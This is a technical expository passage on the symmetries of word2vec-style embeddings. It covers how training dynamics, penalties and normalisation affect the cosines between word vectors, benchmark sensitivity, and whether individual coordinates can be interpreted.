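At the start of training all dot products are zero, so every slope is simply half the difference between the real and made-up counts. While the dot products stay small, G hardly changes. Take one of its singular values, s, with unit singular vectors $\mathbf{u}$ (one entry per word) and $\mathbf{v}$ (one per context), and follow the combinations $\mathbf{a}=W^{\top}\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{b}=C^{\top}\mathbf{v}$. Gradient flow gives

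$$\frac{d\mathbf{a}}{dt}=s\,\mathbf{b},\qquad \frac{d\mathbf{b}}{dt}=s\,\mathbf{a}.$$

With **b** starting at zero, the solution is $\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{a}_0\cosh(st)$ and $\mathbf{b}=\mathbf{a}_0\sinh(st)$. The cosh and sinh factors soon become nearly equal (10.07 and 10.02 at $st = 3$), so the context side becomes almost as large as the word side. Both grow roughly like $e^{st}$, so the patterns with the largest $s$ grow fastest.

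This approximation breaks down once the dot products are no longer small. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, follow a simplified model all the way to the end. They give each word a single vector, so that W = C. They replace the SGNS loss with its fourth-order approximation around zero, and they reweight the pairs so that all pairs count equally. Training then amounts to fitting $WW^{\top}$ by least squares to a table with the entries

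$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the share of pairs made up of words i and j, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the words' own frequencies. For weak associations M is close to PMI, but a pair that never occurs gets −2 instead of minus infinity.

When it starts from very small values, this model learns the eigenvectors of M one at a time, from the largest eigenvalue down. The component along each eigenvector stays near its starting size for a while, then rises quickly and levels off. The wait is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the eigenvalue, so a direction with half the eigenvalue takes about twice as long. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (Min and Vidal, 2025) shows for a related problem that a smaller start separates the steps more sharply, but its result requires a matrix with at least as many columns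 as rows, which word embeddings never have. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) reports that linear networks that start far from zero instead learn all the singular values at the same time.

Karkada and colleagues trained both this model and word2vec (again with one vector per word) on two billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 and d = 200. Word2vec's top three directions correspond to common kinds of article. The words nearest to the first are names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary", which suggests biography. The words nearest to the second include "government", "council" and "national". Those nearest to the third include "adjacent", "located" and "built", which suggests geography. By the hundredth direction, the nearest words ("il", "northern", "di", "worker") no longer have an obvious theme.

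The simplified model had almost the same leading directions as word2vec and solved 65.1 per cent of the analogy questions, against 68.0 per cent for word2vec. Its steps were more distinct than word2vec's. The researchers changed one ingredient at a time and found that the reweighting, not the approximate loss, caused this clean separation. With the exact loss, the weights began to diverge late in training.

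So the length of training affects both which product we get and how it splits into W and C. Stopping early leaves out the weak directions. This may partly explain why word2vec's product fell so far short of the best one in Fonarev and colleagues' experiment, although they did not trace the gap to particular directions. We can't learn anything about balance from the study by Karkada and colleagues, because a model with W = C is balanced by construction, though its vectors can still be rotated.

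### Orientation comes from the random start

Gradient ascent can't remove that freedom either. Suppose we rotate both starting matrices, to WQ and CQ, and then train on the same pairs in the same order with the same negative samples. The product is unchanged, so G is unchanged, and the first step gives

$$WQ+\eta\,G\,CQ=(W+\eta\,GC)\,Q.$$

The same holds for the context vectors. After one step, the rotated run is therefore still the rotated copy of the original run, and repeating the argument extends this to any number of steps, apart from rounding error. The argument fails for a general invertible map $A$, because the word matrix would become $WA+\eta\,GCA^{-\top}$. This equals $(W+\eta GC)A$ in general only if $A^{-\top}=A$, which means $A$ is a rotation.

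The random start therefore determines the orientation of the trained vectors. In the early phase, both **a** and **b** point along $\mathbf{a}_0=W^{\top}\mathbf{u}$, computed from the starting W. Because $\mathbf{a}_0$ is a weighted sum of thousands of random vectors, a pattern such as biography will lie along a random line through the space. Another seed will put it along a different line, and SNAP's program takes its seed from the clock.

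Word2vec draws its starting vectors uniformly from a cube, so their distribution depends slightly on the axes. But the sum of many uniform numbers is very nearly Gaussian, and a Gaussian start has no preferred direction. Swapping two coordinates or flipping a sign also leaves the cube unchanged, so coordinate 17 is exactly as likely as coordinate 18 to end up with any given content.

### Optimisers that treat each coordinate separately

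GloVe's standard training uses AdaGrad, which keeps a running total of squared gradients for each number in the matrices and divides that number's step by the square root of its total. Adam, long the standard optimiser for transformers, also rescales each number's step separately. With either optimiser, rotating the matrices and then taking a step generally gives a different result from taking the step and then rotating.

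The direction of AdaGrad's first step depends on where the axes are. In its plain form, AdaGrad divides each coordinate of the gradient by the square root of a running total of that coordinate's squared gradients. At the first step the total contains only the current gradient, so the division leaves only the signs. A gradient of (2, 1) therefore gives a step along (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the first axis. Rotating everything by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (0.71, 2.12), but the step is still along (1, 1). When this step is rotated back, it lies along the first axis.

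The conservation law fails too, because the two updates no longer share a multiplier. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) compares several optimisers on matrix factorisation with squared error. For ordinary gradient flow, its analysis can use whatever axes suit the target. For Adam, and for an optimiser that uses only the signs of the gradient, its formulas hold only if the patterns in the data already line up with the model's actual coordinates. Muon, a newer optimiser that the paper also studies, doesn't depend on the coordinates in this way, because it sets all the singular values of the gradient matrix to 1, and that operation commutes with rotation.

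After training with AdaGrad, the coordinate axes may differ statistically from other directions, but they need not line up with anything a reader would recognise. AdaGrad treats all coordinates alike, so swapping two coordinates in the initial vectors swaps the same two in the trained vectors. Rotating all the trained vectors together still leaves the fit unchanged.

### A penalty that leaves only rotations

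Instead of relying on a small start, we can change the objective. Mu and colleagues subtract a penalty on the size of all the vectors,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\lVert W\rVert^2+\lVert C\rVert^2\big),$$

where $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries of W and λ sets the strength. They prove that if W and C are an optimal solution with independent columns, then WA and $CA^{-\top}$ are also optimal if and only if A is a rotation.

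One direction is easy, because rotations preserve lengths. For the other, Mu and colleagues use a chain of inequalities, but there is a shorter way. Write the product's singular value decomposition as $U\Sigma V^{\top}$. Then W = US and C = VT for some d by d matrices S and T with $ST^{\top}=\Sigma$. (This S is not the one used above.) Since the columns of U and V are perpendicular and have length 1, W is the same size as S, and C the same size as T. Expanding the square of S − T gives

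$$\tfrac12\lVert W\rVert^2+\tfrac12\lVert C\rVert^2=\sum_i\sigma_i+\tfrac12\lVert S-T\rVert^2,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values. The sum depends only on the product. The last term depends on the split, and it is smallest when S = T. In that case $SS^{\top}=\Sigma$, so S must be $\Sigma^{1/2}$ times a rotation. Each singular value then divides evenly between W and C, and the solution is balanced.

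In the earlier example with three words and two contexts, half the sum of squares is 4.75 for both the original and the rotated vectors, and about 281 after the distorting map A. The smallest value any split can reach is 4.07, so even the original vectors were not quite balanced.

The penalty also ensures that a best solution exists. The log-likelihood can't rise above zero, so if the vectors keep growing, the penalty eventually outweighs any gain in log-likelihood. The theorem doesn't rule out ties between solutions with different products, since it compares only solutions with the same product.

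To test the penalty, Mu and colleagues added it to word2vec, left the other settings at their defaults, and trained on about 128 million words of English Wikipedia, dropping words that occurred fewer than 200 times. They scored the vectors on Google's 19,544 analogy questions. The scoring uses only cosines between word vectors, so distorted angles could lower the score.

| Dimensions | No penalty | λ = 250 | λ = 1,000 |
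|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.564 | 0.565 | 0.540 |
| 300 | 0.677 | 0.691 | 0.659 |
| 500 | 0.691 | 0.704 | 0.655 |
| 1,000 | 0.662 | 0.682 | 0.618 |

At d = 500, accuracy rises from 0.691 to 0.704, while at d = 100 it barely changes. The paper gives one figure per setting, without repeat runs or error bars. Still, accuracy is higher with λ = 250 than with no penalty at each of the ten sizes tested, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

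Mu and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity does more damage in larger spaces.

Reduced overfitting seems a more likely explanation. Besides balancing the two matrices, the penalty adds $\lambda\sum_i\sigma_i$ to the loss, which shrinks the singular values of their product and so changes the model's predictions. Such shrinkage is a standard remedy for overfitting, which usually gets worse as a model grows. Without the penalty, accuracy falls from 0.691 at 500 dimensions to 0.662 at 1,000, as we would expect if the extra dimensions were mostly fitting noise.

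The balance calculation supports the same conclusion. Word2vec's default initialisation should already leave the unpenalised vectors nearly balanced. For a given vocabulary, the starting imbalance falls with the square of d, but the penalty helps the bigger models more. The paper doesn't report a direct test, which would evenly split the product of W and C from the run without a penalty, using its singular value decomposition, and score the new word vectors on the same questions. Every dot product between a word and a context would stay the same, so any gain could come only from the split.

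## Do cosine similarities between words survive the freedom?

Many uses of embeddings, including analogy tests, depend only on the cosines between word vectors. In the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), readers train a small SGNS model and use cosines to list a word's closest neighbours, including "microprocessor" (0.681) and "workstations" (0.631). Rotations preserve these cosines, but most other invertible maps change them without affecting the likelihood.

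| Quantity | Survives any rotation Q? | Survives any invertible map A? |
|---|---|---|
| Dot products between words and contexts | yes | yes |
| Predicted probabilities | yes | yes |
| Singular values of $WC^{\top}$ | yes | yes |
| Exact linear relations, such as **a** − **b** = **c** − **d** | yes | yes |
| Lengths of word vectors | yes | no |
| Cosines between words | yes | no |
| Nearest neighbours by cosine | yes | no |
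| Analogy scores | yes | no |
| Single coordinates | no | no |

The first three quantities in the table depend only on the product $WC^{\top}$, which A leaves unchanged. The order in which the model ranks the contexts of a given word also depends only on this product. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (Zhao and Li, 2026) studies all models that score a pair by the dot product of two learned vectors, and gives an efficient way to compute the singular values of $WC^{\top}$. In the notation used here, their squares are the eigenvalues of the d by d matrix $W^{\top}W\,C^{\top}C$.

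An exact linear relation survives because **a** − **b** − **c** + **d** is the zero vector, and A sends zero to zero. Trained vectors rarely satisfy such a relation exactly, though. "Madrid" − "Spain" + "France" lands somewhere near "Paris", and A can change which word is nearest. To answer "Paris is to France as Madrid is to what?", Preston and colleagues choose the word x with the largest value of

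$$\cos(x,\text{France})-\cos(x,\text{Paris})+\cos(x,\text{Madrid}).$$

The score is a sum of cosines, so it survives whatever they survive. Single coordinates don't survive even a rotation.

A word's nearest neighbour can change while the model's predictions stay the same. If the vector for "car" is (1, 1), "automobile" is (0.3, 1) and "road" is (1, 0.2), then the cosine of "car" is 0.88 with "automobile" and 0.83 with "road". Doubling the first coordinate of every word vector and halving the first coordinate of every context vector leaves all the predictions unchanged, but the cosine with "automobile" drops to 0.84 and the cosine with "road" rises to 0.93.

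Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured this effect in small image classifiers, where the same algebra applies to the last hidden layer and the weights applied to it. Cain multiplied the hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and the weights by its inverse. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two images changed by 0.13 on average. The ten nearest neighbours before and after had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.72 (the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list). Two lists of ten with that overlap share a little over eight neighbours, so roughly one in six changed, not about 28 per cent as Cain concludes. In a network trained on colour photographs, cosines changed less, by 0.05 on average, and the overlap was almost the same.

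### Test scores that change while the likelihood stays the same

Researchers often compare embeddings on word similarity tests, in which people rate how alike the two words in each pair are. An embedding's score is the correlation between these ratings and the cosine similarities between its word vectors. In Preston and colleagues' examples, "smart" and "intelligent" are rated 9.2, and "hard" and "easy" are rated 0.95.

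Carrington and colleagues point out that the training objective has the same value for every A, but the score on such a test is sure to stay the same only if A is a rotation, possibly combined with a change of overall scale. Two equally good solutions of one model can therefore get different scores. They suggest that when one embedding appears to beat another, the difference may largely be due to which solutions the researchers happened to pick.

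When researchers tune the power of the singular values in latent semantic analysis, they follow a curve through the set of solutions. Carrington and colleagues also tested whether this curve is special. They built an embedding from a corpus of historical American English and multiplied its coordinates by powers of various sets of numbers. One set was the singular values, another was 1, 2, 3 and so on, and two were random. On WordSim-353, a test with 353 word pairs, the singular values did no better overall than the arbitrary numbers, and at some powers an arbitrary set did better.

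Carrington and colleagues then multiplied two published sets of 300-dimensional vectors by random matrices. The GloVe vectors were trained on Wikipedia and a news archive, and the word2vec vectors on 100 billion words of Google News. Some matrices were diagonal, which stretched or shrank each coordinate separately, and others were triangular, which also slanted the space. Their non-zero entries were the absolute values of random draws from a normal distribution. The team drew 1,000 matrices of each kind for each test.

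The scores varied considerably, and for GloVe they varied much more under diagonal matrices. Carrington and colleagues suspect that very small factors effectively remove whole coordinates. This is plausible, since on average 24 of the 300 factors are below 0.1, and a coordinate's contribution to a dot product is multiplied by the square of its factor.

The undistorted GloVe vectors scored near the top of the range, although some random distortions beat them. This counts against the suggestion that the trained solution is an arbitrary pick, because an arbitrary pick would usually score near the middle. There is also no natural way to draw an invertible matrix at random. Factors that range from almost 0 to about 3 distort the space far more than word2vec's small, nearly balanced initial values should.

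Finally, Carrington and colleagues searched for the 300 scale factors that gave the best test score. They also tried vectors learned with the columns of W constrained to be perpendicular and of length 1, which gives every direction the same overall strength. The scores are rank correlations with the human ratings, and SimLex-999 is a test with 999 word pairs.

| Test | Vectors | As published | Perpendicular columns | 300 fitted factors |
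|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353 | GloVe | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.679 |
| WordSim-353 | word2vec | 0.700 | 0.645 | 0.797 |
| SimLex-999 | GloVe | 0.371 | 0.402 | 0.560 |
| SimLex-999 | word2vec | 0.441 | 0.475 | 0.583 |

The rise from 0.700 to 0.797 comes from factors that Carrington and colleagues fitted to the same 353 ratings they used for the score. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, warned in a published review that this would be a "critical problem". Carrington and colleagues say that anyone who wanted to use such factors would need cross-validation, which means fitting the factors on some pairs and scoring them on others. Their stated aim was only to show that better-scoring solutions exist.

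Ordinary regression gives a rough idea of how much 300 factors could gain from noise alone. A regression with 300 predictors fitted to 353 random ratings explains on average about 300/352, or 85 per cent, of their variance, which is a correlation of 0.92. With 999 random ratings, the correlation is about 0.55. The scale factors are less flexible than regression weights because they enter the dot products as squares and so cannot give any coordinate a negative weight. The search method, Nelder–Mead, also works poorly with hundreds of variables. Even so, overfitting could account for the whole gain on both tests.

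Research in psychology suggests that some of the gain might be real but limited to particular categories. *Similarity Judgment Within and Across Categories* (Richie and Bhatia, 2021) used human ratings to learn a weight for each dimension of a set of word vectors. The weighted vectors predicted people's judgments substantially better than unweighted ones, but weights learned for one category did not carry over well to others.

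Requiring the columns to be perpendicular gives a fairer idea of how much the choice of solution matters, because this constraint isn't fitted to the ratings. It raised three of the four scores by 0.03 to 0.04 and lowered the fourth by 0.055.

### One adjustable number

Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2018), in *Uncovering divergent linguistic information in word embeddings*, reshaped word vectors with a single adjustable number, α, in place of 300 factors. Their map is

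$$W_\alpha=W E\Lambda^{\alpha},\qquad\text{where}\quad W^{\top}W=E\Lambda E^{\top}.$$

The columns of E are perpendicular directions in the embedding space, and the diagonal matrix Λ measures how strongly the word vectors extend along each of them. At α = 0 the map is only a rotation, so the cosines don't change. A positive α strengthens the directions that were already strong. A negative α evens them out, until at α = −0.5 all directions have equal strength, as they do under the earlier constraint of perpendicular columns.

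At α = 0.5, the dot products between words become the entries of $(WW^{\top})^2$. Two words then count as similar if their similarities to all the other words agree, even if they are not especially similar to each other. Artetxe and colleagues call this second-order similarity, and varying α continuously gives the orders in between.

The map is invertible, so a compensating change to the context vectors keeps the SGNS likelihood the same. In a balanced solution, the singular values of $WC^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ are split equally between $W$ and $C$. Up to a rotation, $W$ is then $U\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $W_\alpha$ is $U\Sigma^{1/2+\alpha}$. Varying $\alpha$ therefore changes the exponent on the singular values, which users of latent semantic analysis had already been exploring.

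Artetxe and colleagues tried 41 values of α between −1 and 1 on published vectors from word2vec, GloVe and fastText, which extends skip-gram by also using pieces of words. They used analogies about meaning and analogies about grammar. SimLex-999 tests strict similarity, as between "car" and "automobile", while MEN tests looser relatedness, as between "car" and "road". Each cell gives the original score, the best score and the α that achieved it.

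| Test | word2vec | GloVe | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies of meaning | 76.49, 81.00 (−0.65) | 83.17, 86.73 (−0.85) | 89.76, 90.85 (−0.45) |
| Analogies of grammar | 74.87, 74.96 (0.10) | 76.19, 76.51 (−0.10) | 82.44, 84.45 (0.25) |
| SimLex-999 | 44.21, 47.81 (−0.70) | 40.70, 51.54 (−0.85) | 50.48, 51.55 (−0.25) |
| MEN | 76.96, 78.09 (−0.30) | 80.06, 84.00 (−0.45) | 83.55, 84.06 (−0.15) |

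All three embeddings do best on analogies of meaning at a lower α than on analogies of grammar, and on strict similarity at a lower α than on relatedness. So no single set of cosines suits every purpose, because a solution that is better at one kind of similarity tends to be worse at another. Artetxe and colleagues also chose α on the test data, but tuning one number leaves far less room for overfitting than tuning 300.

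Their results support Carrington and colleagues' suspicion about comparisons between models better than the fitted factors do. On SimLex-999, the published fastText vectors beat GloVe's by almost ten points. With the best α for each, the gap shrinks to a hundredth of a point. But on grammatical analogies, fastText's lead grows from about six points to about eight. So only some of the differences between embeddings come from the choice of solution.

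How much this matters depends on what people do with the vectors. Artetxe and colleagues also scored the similarity of sentence pairs with two systems. One averaged the word vectors in each sentence and took the cosine of the averages. The other was a neural network, trained on rated examples, that first applied its own linear map to the word vectors. Setting α to 0.5 lowered GloVe's score by 18.19 points in the averaging system but by only 3.69 in the neural network, which can learn to undo the change.

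### Recommender systems and arbitrary cosines

Companies that recommend films or products rely on similar models. They start with a table X that records which users chose which items, and they learn a vector for each user and each item. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, who work at Netflix, ask whether the cosines between item vectors mean anything. They approximate X by $XFH^{\top}$, where the rows of H are the item vectors and the rows of XF are the user vectors, and they compare two ways of penalising large numbers:

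$$\text{product penalty:}\quad \lVert X-XFH^{\top}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert FH^{\top}\rVert^2,$$

$$\text{separate penalties:}\quad \lVert X-XFH^{\top}\rVert^2+\lambda\big(\lVert XF\rVert^2+\lVert H\rVert^2\big).$$

Under the product penalty, the objective depends on F and H only through $FH^{\top}$. We can therefore multiply any column of F by a number and divide the matching column of H by the same number without changing the objective, but this rescaling changes the cosines between items.

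Steck and colleagues give an extreme example in which the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items. The best product is then $VDV^{\top}$, where V is a square matrix with perpendicular rows of length 1 and D is diagonal. If all of D is put into F, the item vectors are the rows of V. Every cosine between two different items is then zero, so each item is similar only to itself, which they call "quite a bizarre result". If D is put into H instead, the cosines are generally not zero, even though the recommendations are the same.

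Skip-gram can't make every pair of word vectors perpendicular, because a 300-dimensional space has room for only 300 mutually perpendicular vectors and a vocabulary is much larger. But if A stretches a single direction enough, nearly every cosine approaches 1 or −1.

For a more realistic case, Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five clusters and fitted 50-dimensional vectors. They then rescaled the columns of the product-penalty solution in three reasonable ways. The three resulting tables of cosines differed greatly in how clearly they showed the clusters, although all came from the same fitted model.

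Separate penalties remove this freedom and leave only rotations, as Mu and colleagues proved for SGNS with the same kind of penalty. The cosines are then unique. Steck and colleagues do not settle whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity, and they cite experiments in which the product penalty predicted new data more accurately. A company that switches to separate penalties to get unique cosines may therefore make worse recommendations.

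### Normalising during training

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts this algebra but attributes the problem to the training. If every item vector must have length 1 throughout training, the stretched solution is not allowed, because stretching the space gives some vectors the wrong length. Dividing the vectors by their lengths after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already changed their directions. CLIP, which matches images with captions, and many other recent models normalise during training.

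The paper's proof has a gap because it overlooks that changes to different coordinates can cancel. Bouhsine considers only transformations that scale each coordinate by its own factor, and argues that these can't preserve every vector's length unless the vectors are zero in every coordinate whose size changes. But take the vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiply the first coordinates by 1.22 and the second by 0.71, and they become (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Their lengths are still 1, but their cosine is now 0.5.

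Such exceptions disappear when there are enough vectors in sufficiently varied directions. Each vector whose length must stay the same puts one linear condition on the symmetric matrix $AA^{\top}$. With d = 300 this matrix has 45,150 free entries, so 45,150 vectors in general position leave only rotations. Many vocabularies are larger than that. Zhao and Li are more cautious and say that normalising only one of the two sets of vectors carries no guarantee, because the remaining freedom depends on how the trained vectors are arranged.

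If training normalises both the word and context vectors, the score for a word and a context is their cosine. Zhao and Li prove that exactly the rotations then remain, provided that the vectors fill out the space. The map A does not change the dot product of a word vector and a context vector, so it keeps the score the same only if it also preserves the product of their lengths for every pair. To do that, A must multiply the lengths of all word vectors by the same factor, so it is a rotation times a number.

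Normalising also limits what the model can express. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so if SGNS used cosines as its scores, its predicted probabilities would all lie between 0.27 and 0.73. It could not produce even the best value for "snow" and "cold", which is only 1.4. Models such as CLIP avoid this by multiplying the cosine by a scaling factor.

### Which argument applies to skip-gram?

SGNS scores pairs by unnormalised dot products, and in its ordinary form it has no penalty. Formally, it is in the same position as Steck and colleagues' model with the product penalty, so its likelihood does not determine the cosines between words. Bouhsine's defence does not apply to SGNS, and Bouhsine advises against using cosines on the vectors of any model trained on dot products without first retraining the model.

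That is too strict for word2vec. Bouhsine argues that the angles in such a model reflect the path of the optimiser and not the data. But gradient training from a small start should end close to a balanced solution, and for a balanced solution we have

$$WW^{\top}=U\Sigma U^{\top}=\big(WC^{\top}CW^{\top}\big)^{1/2}.$$

The right-hand side depends only on the product $WC^{\top}$. The text therefore shapes these cosines through the product, and the training procedure splits each singular value equally between words and contexts. One of the NeurIPS reviewers made this objection to Carrington and colleagues, arguing that an algorithm that treats the two sets of vectors alike acts as an implicit constraint. For the same reason, repeated runs of word2vec from different random starts should differ very little in the ways that change cosines.

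Still, the equal split is a by-product of the algorithm, and nothing in the text favours it. Other splits sometimes agree better with human judgment, as word2vec's best values of α, which range from −0.70 to 0.10, show. A cosine of 0.68 from word2vec therefore depends on the split as well as the text. If a cosine from GloVe differs, part of the difference may come from the split, because GloVe's optimiser doesn't follow the same conservation law.

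Steck and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice by comparing the model's predictions instead of its vectors. For skip-gram, this means describing each word by its row of $WC^{\top}$, the list of its dot products with every context, and taking cosines between rows. These cosines are the same for every A, and they take little computation because the dot product of two rows is $\mathbf{w}^{\top}(C^{\top}C)\,\mathbf{w}'$, which requires only the word vectors and one 300 by 300 matrix.

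In a balanced solution $C^{\top}C$ equals $W^{\top}W$, so the cosines that the likelihood determines are the ones that Artetxe and colleagues get at α = 0.5. All their best results on word similarity came from negative values of α, and setting α to 0.5 lowered GloVe's score on sentences by 18 points. These cosines may therefore be worse guides to meaning than the ones that depend on the equal split.

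## What does a single coordinate say about a word?

Training from small initial values nearly fixes the angles between word vectors, but their orientation, and therefore every coordinate, depends on the random seed. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, complains that many researchers still work with coordinates directly and ignore how retraining would change them. Typically, a researcher sorts the vocabulary by one coordinate, say coordinate 17, finds "king" and "queen" at the top, and concludes that this coordinate encodes royalty.

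### Any direction can be coordinate 17

Coordinate 17 of a word is the dot product of its vector with $\mathbf{e}_{17}$, the vector that has a 1 in the seventeenth place and zeros elsewhere. Rotating the embedding by Q turns the word vector $\mathbf{w}$, written as a column, into $Q^{\top}\mathbf{w}$. Its new coordinate 17 is

$$(Q^{\top}\mathbf{w})\cdot\mathbf{e}_{17}=\mathbf{w}\cdot(Q\,\mathbf{e}_{17})=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{q}_{17},$$

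where $\mathbf{q}_{17}$ is the seventeenth column of Q. This column can be any vector of length 1, because we can always find 299 more that are perpendicular to it and to each other. So every direction in the space is coordinate 17 of some solution with exactly the same likelihood. With a general invertible map A, the column can be any non-zero vector at all.

The random start determines which of these solutions training reaches, so the label "dimension 17 encodes royalty" describes the rotation that one training run happened to produce. The corpus can at most determine that the space contains a royalty direction. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves the same result for vectors that represent categories in a prediction model, and advises readers to interpret structural relationships instead of coordinate values.

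Six invented words in two dimensions are enough to see the effect. The table gives their vectors before and after two clockwise rotations.

| Word | Original | Rotated by 53° | Rotated by 90° | Nearest neighbour in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (5, 1) | (3.8, −3.4) | (1, −5) | queen |
| queen | (4, 2) | (4.0, −2.0) | (2, −4) | king |
| apple | (1, 5) | (4.6, 2.2) | (5, −1) | pear |
| pear | (0, 4) | (3.2, 2.4) | (4, 0) | apple |
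| hammer | (−4, −1) | (−3.2, 2.6) | (−1, 4) | nail |
| nail | (−3, −2) | (−3.4, 1.2) | (−2, 3) | hammer |

"King" and "queen" rank highest on the original first axis, so a reader would call it royalty. After the 53-degree rotation, the order is "apple", "queen", "king", "pear", which suggests no label. After the 90-degree rotation, "apple" and "pear" rank highest, and the axis seems to be about fruit. Neither rotation changes any of the cosines.

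### What a coordinate may still tell us

The rotated vectors still contain the information about royalty. A classifier that picks out royal words by taking a weighted sum of the coordinates works equally well after a rotation, as long as we rotate its weights too. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) calls the individual dimensions of GloVe and word2vec "highly uninterpretable" but adds that the embeddings capture semantic structure, because similar words are close together.

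A coordinate can also correlate with a meaning by chance. If royalty lies along a random direction in a 300-dimensional space, its cosine with a given axis is typically about $1/\sqrt{300}$, or 0.06, but the best match among the 300 axes should reach about 0.18. If we try 110 unrelated meanings, the best match among the 33,000 pairs of meaning and axis should be near 0.25.

If the words spread equally in all directions, these cosines are also the correlations across the vocabulary. For a direction with nine times the average variance, the correlation with its best-matching axis rises from 0.18 to nearly 0.5. So anyone looking for a coordinate that tracks a strong pattern has a fair chance of finding one that does so moderately well. The correlation is real but specific to that training run.

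GloVe's optimiser, AdaGrad, may also set the axes apart from other directions. One could test this by rotating the trained vectors at random and checking whether the original coordinates are easier to interpret than the rotated ones. Even if they were, the same meanings could appear on different coordinates in the next training run.

### Finding the odd word out

The usual way to check how coherent raw coordinates are comes from research on topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of word probabilities. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but highly probable in another. They shuffled the six words and asked people to pick the one that didn't belong. Most people readily spot "apple" among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig"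 and "cow", but they can only guess in a set such as "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire". A topic's score is the fraction of people who find the intruder.

(Topics have firmer axes than word vectors to begin with. Probabilities can't be negative, and most rotations would make some of them so.)

For an embedding, the top words are those with the highest values on one coordinate. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) calls the test the "de facto" evaluation of interpretability.

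Subramanian and colleagues used four top words and one intruder per question, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. They tested published 300-dimensional vectors, and took the majority answer of three online workers on each question. The workers found 26.08 per cent of the intruders for word2vec and 22.97 per cent for GloVe. With 300 questions per embedding, chance typically moves the score by about 2.3 points, so the GloVe result is indistinguishable from guessing and the word2vec result is slightly better. When they converted the word2vec vectors into vectors with 1,000 coordinates, mostly zero and never negative, the workers found 74.83 per cent of the intruders, so the test can produce high scores.

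Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, ran the test on SGNS itself. They trained 512-dimensional vectors on a corpus of mostly news and parliamentary text and tested both ends of every coordinate, for 1,024 questions in total. Three annotators found 31 per cent of the intruders on average, while guessing would again find 20 per cent. With this many questions, luck can't explain the difference.

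All three annotators chose the intruder in 9 per cent of the questions, but in 12 per cent they all chose the same wrong word. Random guessing would give about 1 and 3 per cent. The annotators evidently found certain words odd, but often for reasons that had nothing to do with the coordinate.

A better judge did not uncover subtle themes in the raw coordinates that the annotators might have missed. Musil and Mareček also used the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, and compared the raw coordinates with axes from independent component analysis, which looks for directions where the words' values are far from a bell curve. GPT-4 found more intruders than GPT-3.5 on those axes, 524 against 467, but slightly fewer on the raw coordinates, 273 against about 292. However, they tested GPT-4 on only a limited number of examples.

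The top words for a coordinate usually have no obvious theme. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, list "householder", "asked", "indicted", "there" and "ethnic" for one coordinate of a skip-gram model. Another has "score", "two", "best", "three" and "four", which suggest numbers, but they found only a few such coordinates among the 300.

High-dimensional geometry explains why. Imagine a vocabulary of 300,000 words whose vectors are pure random noise in 300 dimensions. The top five words on a coordinate have values about 4.35 standard deviations above the mean, which sounds like a lot to have in common. But their other 299 coordinates are unrelated, so the cosine between two of them averages only about

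$$\frac{4.35^2}{299+4.35^2}\approx 0.06.$$

Two words can therefore both have extreme values on a coordinate and still have almost nothing to do with each other.

### The distance ratio

Human judges are slow and expensive. Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, replaced them with a calculation. If a coordinate is coherent, its top words should be close to each other and far from the intruder. For each coordinate k, they compute the average distance between the intruder and the top five words, $\text{inter}_k$, and the average distance among the top five, $\text{intra}_k$. The distance ratio is the average of their quotients over all coordinates:

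$$\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{\text{inter}_k}{\text{intra}_k}.$$

Sun and colleagues measured straight-line distance and got 1.12 for skip-gram and 1.07 for GloVe. Park and colleagues used cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine, and got 1.258 and 1.095.

The vectors in the noise example contain no meaning, yet their ratio is about 1.08, so a baseline of 1 is too low. The top words have an average cosine distance of 0.94 from each other, while the intruder's distance from them is slightly over 1 because it comes from the lower half of the coordinate. By this rough estimate, Park and colleagues' GloVe coordinates score barely above noise, while their skip-gram coordinates score clearly above it.

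Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, object to the ratio for a related reason. The embedding supplies both the top words and the distances used to score them, so the two are not independent. They think replacing people with an algorithm "largely invalidates the test". The ratio is useful for comparing many sets of axes quickly, but only a human test can show that a coordinate means something to a reader.

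### A total that no rotation can change

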